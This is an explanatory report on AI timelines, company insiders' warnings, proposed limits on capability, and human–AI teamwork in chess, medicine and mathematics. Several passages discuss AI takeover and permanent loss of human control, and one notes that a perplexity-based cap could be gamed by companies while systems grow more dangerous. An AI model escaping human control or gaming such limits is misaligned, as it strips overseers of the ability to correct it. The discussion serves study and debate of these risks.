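Other tests suggest that AI still chooses research less well than people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. A leading model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers themselves. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI agents propose research from the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what people published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on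 concrete approaches. Both tests score AI by how closely it matches human researchers, so a good idea that no human had would score badly. Even so, they test the choice of what to work on, which is a large part of deciding in research and which TasteVal leaves out.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that research on one chip improves at the same rate as research on many thousands.

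### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, has said that human-level AI is at least a decade away and probably much more. He thinks that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world and that more training on text won't supply it. Their progress in mathematics and programming since then is hard to reconcile with a low limit on their abilities in general, but neither subject requires an understanding of the physical world.

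In April 2025 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of the research group Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to replace people across the economy was probably decades away. They doubted Good's loop in particular, because AI research needs chips and experiments as well as clever researchers. If a company had a million artificial researchers, most of them would soon be waiting for hardware. TasteVal bears on this objection, because a researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient as the expert gets as much from one hour of computing as the expert gets from 2.3 hours. This eases the shortage but doesn't remove it.

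Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, which seems right for most of the economy. Their view is least convincing for AI research, where the company that builds a tool is also its first user and needs nobody's permission to use it. A forecaster could consistently expect machines to run AI research within two years and an ordinary hospital to still be buying older technology in ten.

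### Warnings from inside the companies and a proposed limit

Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports his warning that some people who work on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't claim it was fake. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives his reason, which is that researchers who see the danger carry on because they believe a competitor would otherwise go faster.

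Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. On his estimate, the chance of permanently losing control is presumably at least as high, since people could also lose control and survive.

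Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement with no published calculation behind it. Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, and so probably had little reason to advertise AI products by calling them dangerous, as sceptics have long suspected AI companies of doing. A better reason for caution is that insiders work among people who share their assumptions, although they have also seen systems that outsiders haven't.

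At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies slow their race by agreeing on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

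Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. One advantage of perplexity is that it's a single number companies already know how to calculate.

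Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. This can presumably make a model a much better programmer or hacker without making it any better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its systems became more dangerous. That is a serious flaw in the measure but not an argument against having limits, and a set of tests closer to TasteVal might work better.

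An agreement of this kind would also change how we should interpret the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, or at least that nobody deliberately slows them down much. Lifland and his co-authors published their forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause. If companies did pause, we could learn little from a missed date in 2027 about whether the forecast had been right.

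In the table, only Hubinger's estimate is for an irreversible loss, and none is for the handover of decisions itself.

| Estimate | Event dated | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force study group, cited by Licklider | Machines alone do much thinking of military significance | Not before 1980 | Expert group |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Personal judgement |
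| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence by any route | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trends |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | Around 2045 | Growth of computing power |
| Kruel's interviews, from 2011 | Human-level AI in science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 50% by 2035 | 20 experts' answers |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Survey of researchers |
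| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Survey of researchers |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | General AI | 50% by 2033 | Pooled forecasts |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Trends, a model and judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends, a model and judgement |
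| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Over 10% within a decade | Personal judgement |

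## Chess: from human players to human–computer teams to computers alone

Forecasters are trying to predict when other fields will go through a change that chess has already gone through. People once played better than machines, then teams of people and machines played better than either alone, and now chess programs, called engines, play at least as well on their own as they do with human help.

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. He narrowly won a match against IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but humans could still compete with computers after its victory. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls drawing two matches in 2003 against programs running on commercial servers. In his view, such matches were interesting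 only from 1994 to 2004, because the machines were too weak before that and too strong afterwards.

In León, Spain, in 1998, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match of what Kasparov called "Advanced Chess", in which each player used a chess program running on a PC beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, which is plausible, though ten games across the two matches are too few to be sure.

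In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could take any help from computers or other people. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster who also had computers. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs, which he denied.

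Kasparov concluded that when both sides used machines, weak players with a better way of working could beat strong players. One tournament is limited evidence for that claim, but the idea spread well beyond chess. By 2016 the US deputy defence secretary was talking about "centaur warfighting", borrowing the chess players' name for a human–computer team.

### What people added

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose up to three possible moves, from their own experience or from the engines' suggestions. Each analysed different continuations, and they compared the evaluations of the best ones by two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had also studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, so they had some idea of when to distrust it.

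They were looking especially for the horizon effect. An engine can search only so many moves ahead, so it may misjudge a position if the decisive event comes later. If a sacrifice pays off after fifteen moves, an engine that searches twelve moves ahead counts only the lost piece. A person who suspects that the sacrifice works can enter the first few moves and let the engine search again from there.

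Preparation helped too. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of games on Playchess, so when it came up in the final, he and Cramton could play quickly while their opponent used up his time. Later in that game they rejected a move that almost every engine preferred, because they thought another would force the opponent's queen onto a worse square.

People clearly influenced how the teams played. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) examined later freestyle tournaments in which the human had the final say on every move. It found that the teams steered games towards positions with few reasonable moves, much as unaided people do and more than engines do. A team that always played its engine's first choice would not have shown this preference.

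### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A regular club player has a rating of roughly 1200 to 1800, and the best players in the world are above 2800. Cramton's rating was 1685. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. If a player is rated *d* points above the opponent, the expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

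For equal players, *d* is 0 and the expected score is ½. A player rated 400 points higher should score ten times as much as the opponent.

Suppose a person rated 2850 plays an engine rated 3600. Then *d* is −750, and 10^(750/400) is about 75, so the person's expected score is 1/76, or about 1.3%. A person who never won would have to draw about one game in 38 to reach that score.

The result is less precise than it looks, because ratings compare only players who have played each other or share opponents. People and engines each earn their ratings against their own kind, so the two scales may not match. TechSpot puts the engine Stockfish at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever. The person in the example would still lose heavily if the true gap were somewhat different, scoring about 3% at 600 points and about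 0.6% at 900.

### When engines caught up with the teams

Regan and colleagues avoided the problem of separate scales by rating moves instead of results. They had a strong engine analyse each game and estimated the rating that matched the quality of the moves. In three freestyle finals from 2007 and 2008, the teams played at a level of 3106, while the best engines of the time, playing alone, reached 2985. Under the Elo formula, a side with a 121-point lead should score about 67%. The lead shrinks to 56 points if the analysis excludes moves after move 60, because the engines played many more long games.

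Other measures are less favourable to the teams. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an earlier analysis by Regan, compared team and engine performances from 2005 to 2008. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by agreement with a strong engine's preferred move, but slightly less than their proportional share when ranked by lowest average error.

By 2013, engines alone had reached a rating of 3083, and Regan and colleagues concluded that human–computer teams had lost their advantage. But they compared teams from 2008 with engines from 2013. A team in 2013 could also have used the newer engines, and there had been no freestyle tournament of similar quality since 2008 to show how much a person would have added.

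The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allows a fairer comparison, because its 30 entrants could choose in each round whether to play as a team or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the score after 18 of the 29 rounds. The teams led the engines 53½–42½ (56%), with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. But the teams had White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54%, and a lead that small could be luck. One private engine, running on powerful hardware, had an even score against the teams over 30 games.

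A team led by Anson Williams won the Freestyle Battle 2014 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014), but most of the entrants were teams. A single tournament is also a poor guide to relative strength. In 2007, an engine running alone on 32 processors won a qualifying event (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It came only sixth in the final, which was won by a team that included the engine's own programmer (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

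In 2017 an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, and the best human–computer team came third. That December, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules, and had beaten a champion engine. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had held up freestyle teams as a model for future work, wrote on his blog Marginal Revolution, in *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), that the age was surely over for now, and that people should keep away from AlphaZero and let it play.

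The teams therefore had a fairly clear lead from 2005 to 2008, a doubtful one in 2014 and probably none after 2017. The cyborg period in chess, counted from Kasparov's match in León, lasted between ten and twenty years.

### Why the human contributions lost their value

A person who can see further ahead than a chess engine is useful only while the engine's search is shallow. Faster hardware let engines search further, and neural networks trained on huge numbers of games made them better at judging what they couldn't search. Engines still made mistakes, but people could spot fewer of them.

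A game from the 2014 tournament shows how hard this had become. Erdogan Günes could have won by giving check with his queen, but several engines evaluated the check as a draw. Günes, whose role was to catch what his engines missed, trusted them and exchanged pieces into an even ending. The win depended on a rook sacrifice that paid off only about ten moves later. In tests afterwards, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check and Houdini took 80. Günes's opponent noticed it during the game because he was running a third engine, Komodo.

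Choosing between engines was useful as long as they recommended different moves and people could tell which was right. In 2018 Cowen expected people to have this job again once there were several programs like AlphaZero that favored different moves. But in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he reported that a program was doing the choosing. DeepMind had combined up to ten systems trained for different strategies, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

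People may also be worse than machines at knowing when human judgement is useful. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Leela, an engine trained by playing against itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human moves. The pair could do much better than either program alone if something picked the right one for each move. In the published version, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) found that a chess expert could recognise only a small part of this advantage, and that a network trained without chess expertise did better than the expert. Maia is only a model of a human player, but the result suggests that human-like moves can still be useful when a human is no longer the best judge of when to use them.

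A person who manages the engine's time also uses some of it. Nickel points out that an engine left alone loses no time while someone reads a screen and enters a move, and that it keeps calculating throughout the opponent's turn. To be useful, a human manager has to save more time than their involvement uses.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) note in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that a person who can overrule a much stronger engine has more chances to spoil its moves than to improve them. They also cite tournament evidence that ordinary chess skill predicted results less well once strong engines were involved, while skill at selecting and tuning engines became more important. They take this to mean that the human contribution can shift to other work and needn't disappear. That is true, but DeepMind's program shows that machines can do that other work too.

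### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. With that much time, human guidance should help here if it still helps anywhere.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, is gloomy about the game. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his with only two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He used to out-research his opponents. In one game he rejected the move given in a respected book, which engines of the time also favoured, and found a rook move that led to a winning ending the engines could not yet detect.

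*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that around 98% of games in many tournaments are now draws. The final of the 34th world championship began in December 2024. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) says that 54% of its games had finished by August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws!"

This doesn't quite show that the players contribute nothing. Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, and engines now prevent nearly all serious mistakes. A player with a brilliant idea may therefore get the same half point as one who copies the engine's moves. Edwards had such an idea in his final, a slow plan to force an opponent's pawn down the board. He believed it would work, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried something quicker, and the game was drawn.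 He thinks long manoeuvres like this may be the main hope people have left.

A better test would be to enter some engines without human guidance and see whether they lose more often than the guided ones. Even that would take a great many games, because if 98% are drawn, a 78-game tournament produces only one or two wins.

### Go

Go went through the same change faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016, and a stronger version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 the next year. If a person could ever improve on the best Go program by working with it, that period probably lasted no longer than a year or so.

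People learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to assess more than five million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved after AlphaGo appeared, and players tried more new ideas. In chess, Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which four elite grandmasters performed better after studying ideas extracted from AlphaZero.

This kind of augmentation is attractive because the players afterwards make every decision without a machine, but it doesn't let them keep up with the programs. If the 2850-rated player in the earlier example gained 100 points from such lessons, a huge improvement at that level, the expected score against the engine would rise from 1.3% to 2.3%. The programs also improve. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games, soon surpassed the versions that had beaten Lee and Ke.

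### How far the analogy goes

Chess and Go suit machines unusually well. The rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear result, so an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn which moves win. A bank can't make the same loan a million times, and it may wait years to learn whether one loan was a mistake. Human–computer teams might well keep their lead for longer in work like lending.

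The rules of chess define checkmate, so no one has to tell an engine what counts as winning. In the war on Iran, by contrast, commanders could count the targets they had destroyed and still disagree about whether they were winning, and a machine that is better at hitting targets doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Even correspondence players have had to reconsider what they want from a game. In November 2025 a tournament began testing a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. Under his system, a draw can give three points to the player whose remaining pieces are worth more and one point to the other (a rook counts for more than a knight, for example). An engine can calculate how to score well under the old system or the new one, but people had to decide whether the player with the more valuable pieces deserves more points for a draw.

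When decisions have no clear result, people can also fail without anyone noticing. Freestyle players learned from the score tables that their corrections had stopped helping. A loan officer or a general who regularly makes a good system's decisions worse may never find out, and may keep the authority to overrule it for years because nobody can show the harm.

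## Doctors and mathematicians working with AI

Doctors get less feedback than chess players, because a patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis or go to another hospital. To measure what a doctor adds, researchers can take cases with known answers and give them to doctors alone, an AI alone, and doctors who use the AI.

Many experiments don't test the AI alone, so they can show that software helps doctors but not that doctors improve on the software's results. Doctors using the software can easily beat unaided doctors and still do worse than the software alone.

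### Teams compared with people and with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people, an AI and the two together on the same task. The teams beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). But they fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, a gap statisticians usually call small.

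The teams fell 0.27 short when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they had to create something. That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work usually includes filling in routine details, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance.

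Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that didn't generate text or images. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Without the most unusual experiments, the gap was 0.20. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

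*AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to find papers and extract their results, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Still, two sets of experiments with almost no overlap produced similar results, so better AI doesn't seem to have made people better at working with it.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision. On average, this control made the results worse when the AI was the better performer. A hospital might reasonably accept worse results in return for a doctor who can explain a diagnosis and answer for it, but a company with less at stake might not.

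### When a person improves on the AI

Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*. A person reviews every answer, fixes a fraction *c* of the AI's errors and spoils a fraction *e* of its right answers by changing them to wrong ones. The team is right if the AI was right and the person left the answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and the person fixed it. The probability of this is:

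*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The AI alone is right with probability *a*. Subtracting *a* from the team's figure leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *ae*, so the team beats the AI only if:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ae*

When a person fixes half of the AI's errors, *c* is 0.5. If the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases, the person fixes 20 of its 40 errors, and can change up to 19 right answers to wrong ones and still help. If the AI is right in 92 of 100 cases, the person fixes only 4 of its 8 errors, so spoiling 4 right answers cancels the benefit.

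| AI alone is right | Errors in 100 cases | Errors the person fixes | Share of right answers the person must stay below spoiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 73% | 27 | 13.5 | 18% |
| 83% | 17 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 92% | 8 | 4 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

A person can thus go from helping to harming just because the AI improves, even if their own skill stays the same, as happened to the chess teams. To improve on the 92% system, even someone who caught all its errors would have to spoil fewer than 8.7% of its right answers.

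Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks that show how much the accuracy of a human-AI team depends on the person's own skill. Researchers used the same experimental design for both, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 69% of the time. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and with the AI they were right 90% of the time.

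To raise the score from 73 to 90 in 100, the bird-watchers must have fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. The review-readers lowered it from 73 to 69. If they fixed half of the AI's errors, they must also have spoiled about 24% of its right answers, well over the 18% limit for breaking even. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it. Across all the experiments, teams gained 0.46 where people alone did better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI alone did better. Teamwork seems to help where people are already better than the AI, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes it will help them catch up where they are worse.

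The formula gives every error equal weight, although some errors harm patients more than others. A doctor who wrongly overrides the AI on three harmless conditions and catches one cancer it missed lowers the team's score but has probably done more good than harm.

### Trials with doctors

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked the doctors' reasoning, including the evidence they gave for and against each possible diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

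The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet having it hardly helped the doctors. These scores are marks for reasoning, not shares of correct diagnoses, so the 92% can't be used as *a* in the formula.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors got no training, and 29 of the 50 had never used it or used it less than once a month. Clinicians had also collected and summarised the facts of each case beforehand, which is a large part of diagnosis. GPT-4 worked through the six cases only three times, so the estimate of its lead over the unaided doctors was uncertain, ranging from 2 to 30 points.

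Doctors benefited more from AI in later trials. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on how to treat and follow up patients. *From Tool to Teammate* gave doctors a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to collaborate and gave its opinion either before or after the doctor's own. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, AI improved the doctors' scores in both trials, though doctors in the treatment trial also took longer. Better design can evidently keep doctors from wasting the AI's help. But the teams didn't reliably beat the AI alone in either trial, so these trials don't show that the doctors added anything to what the AI could do by itself.

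People who know little about a problem can gain a lot from AI, even by just accepting its answer. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with AI put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85% and zero.

The effect of AI help is harder to see with real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Failures were so rare that even a good tool could have reduced them only slightly. The trial compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone, so it did not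 test whether the clinicians improved on the AI.

Microsoft's study, published in the journal Science on 22 October 2026, compared doctors with an AI but did not test them working together. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the procedure. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record and makes up a realistic result if the record has none. Another program grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as correct.

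Microsoft's system imitates a panel of experts who discuss the case and revise their theories as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). On more than 300 very hard cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors weren't specialists working together, as they might be on such cases in a hospital, so the result doesn't compare AI with medicine as a whole. But on more typical emergency cases, which should be familiar to a generalist, the AI still led by 80% to 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

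In another study in Science that year, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, outperformed doctors on a range of diagnostic tasks that included real emergency cases, according to epocrates' summary, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

Results like these measure *a* but not *c* or *e*. By the formula, a doctor who fixed half of the Microsoft system's errors would have to leave about 90% of its correct diagnoses unchanged. That may be hard for someone who would have reached only 36% of the diagnoses unaided.

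### How doctors respond to right and wrong advice

Some studies come closer to measuring *c* and *e*. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions without AI and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor took its advice 64.3% of the time and otherwise kept the wrong answer.

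This allows a rough estimate of *e*. The doctors were wrong on about 29% of questions at first. If that was also true of the questions the AI got right, they would have spoiled about 36% of 29%, or roughly 10%, of its right answers. At that rate, a doctor who fixes half of the AI's errors would improve the results of a system that is right 60% of the time, but worsen those of one that is right 92% of the time. The true value of *e* is probably lower, because questions that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for doctors too.

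The same study found that doctors accepted correct AI advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, up from 34% without one. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, down from 92%. A citation therefore lowers both *e* and *c*. It makes doctors more trusting, which helps only if the AI is usually right, and does little to help them tell good advice from bad.

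*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first diagnoses with AI help, depending on the doctor. Some of the other errors presumably remained because the AI was wrong too.

Clinicians in Kenya let most of an AI's harmful advice into their final notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from clinics where a language model commented on the clinicians' notes. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. The clinicians kept out the other 48, or about 42%, which is not far from the 0.5 assumed above for *c*.

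The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice, leaving 62% of the notes unchanged although the AI's guidance followed local guidelines 99% of the time. Automation bias can't explain both mistakes, and haste seems at least as likely. Still, in 118 records, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk in their own first notes.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

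Alpöge released no paper, only 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running four checks at the University of Waterloo, including one with a separately written checker. The checks found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge says he had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool he thought it might need. He and Claude worked on it together for some months. By his account, he had them combine two very different ideas that had worked in a simplified version of the problem, and he then found the full-scale setting that resembled that version.

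Claude then proposed a step that he expects will astonish other mathematicians, and it took the argument into a branch of number theory that he says he has little mastery of. When he announced the proof, he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. He relied on Claude even for a timeline of how they had found the proof.

By Alpöge's account, he chose the goal and the approach, and Claude did much of the technical work and had some of the best ideas. He wrote the account soon after the discovery, in great excitement and as an employee of the company that makes Claude, so he may have given either of them too much credit. Whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on it, but the claim that the proof took a team does, and nobody tested that claim by giving Claude the same problem and computing power without him.

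The formula suggests why a person may stay useful for longer in mathematics than in medicine. Lean rejects any proof with a gap in it, so a mathematician's bad idea can't turn a valid proof into an invalid one, and *e* is close to zero. Even someone who has one good idea in a hundred can therefore improve the team's chances, although the bad ideas take up time, as human help did in chess. No program can check a diagnosis this way before the doctor acts on it.

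AI has also made major discoveries alone. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm with no human input, though someone at Anthropic presumably chose the problem. The algorithm determines whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple conditions. It refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that any program for this problem must take exponentially longer as the list grows.

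Famous results therefore don't always require human guidance, whatever Alpöge contributed to his. The two problems are too different to compare directly, and the problems AI solves alone may be the ones that suit it best. But if a model can reach such a result without help, the cyborg period in mathematics could well be short.

People still help decide what the Riemann proof proves. Lean can confirm that the code establishes five theorems, but a person has to read them and judge whether they state the hypothesis. This kind of human control is workable because it means reading a few pages rather than 17 million lines, but it gives people very little understanding of why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, and the 22 November version still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow.

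### Loss of skill

People may be able to fix a smaller fraction of errors if relying on AI makes them worse at the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI marked suspicious spots during the examination. The AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

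Another study that Sánchez reviews measured the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without the AI, before and after they had used it routinely. That share fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This was a single study comparing two periods, and the patients or the workload might have changed between them. It also can't distinguish lost skill from lost attention. A doctor used to a marker on the screen may look less carefully when none appears, and might recover after a few weeks without markers. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

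If the loss is real, it matters most when the AI is switched off or misses something. Suppose the ability to catch the AI's errors also falls by a fifth, so that *c* drops from 0.5 to 0.4. If the AI is right 92% of the time, the limit on spoiled answers then falls from 4.3% to 3.5%. This change is small, but the AI is probably improving at the same time, which lowers the limit further.

The effect on people who are still learning could be larger. Alpöge recognised a promising approach partly because he had spent years studying the tools of his field. A student who can ask Claude for those tools has less reason to study them, and may never learn to guide Claude as he did.

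Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to protect their judgement. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had trained in how AI works. Hospitals could instead require doctors to do some examinations without AI to keep in practice. On the trial's figures, doctors would then miss an adenoma that the AI would have helped them find in about one in seven of the patients they examined unaided. Most of these adenomas would be small, and the trial didn't measure how many would have become cancers, but few patients would volunteer to be examined without AI.

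## Brain–computer interfaces as a way to keep pace

Doctors and mathematicians who work with AI read its answers on a screen and reply by typing or speaking. Some people think this slow exchange holds human–AI teams back and want to replace it with a brain–computer interface, a device that connects a computer to the nervous system to read signals from it or send signals to it. Warwick tested one on a nerve in his arm. Several companies now place them in the brain, so far only in people with severe injuries or illnesses.

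### The case for merging

In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the German magazine Focus that computers were doubling their performance every 18 months while human intellect was not, and that they might develop intelligence and take over. He wanted engineers to connect brains directly to computers as soon as possible, "so that artificial brains contribute to human intelligence rather than opposing it". A connection alone wouldn't ensure that artificial brains help people rather than oppose them.

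Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, based his case for brain implants mainly on speed. At a conference in Dubai in 2017, he said that computers could communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone communicated at about ten. He thought a faster link to the brain could merge human and machine intelligence in a symbiosis, and might solve the problem of controlling AI. He has kept to this ambition, and IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* quotes him as saying that implants would at some point go beyond correcting what had gone wrong and start "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically".

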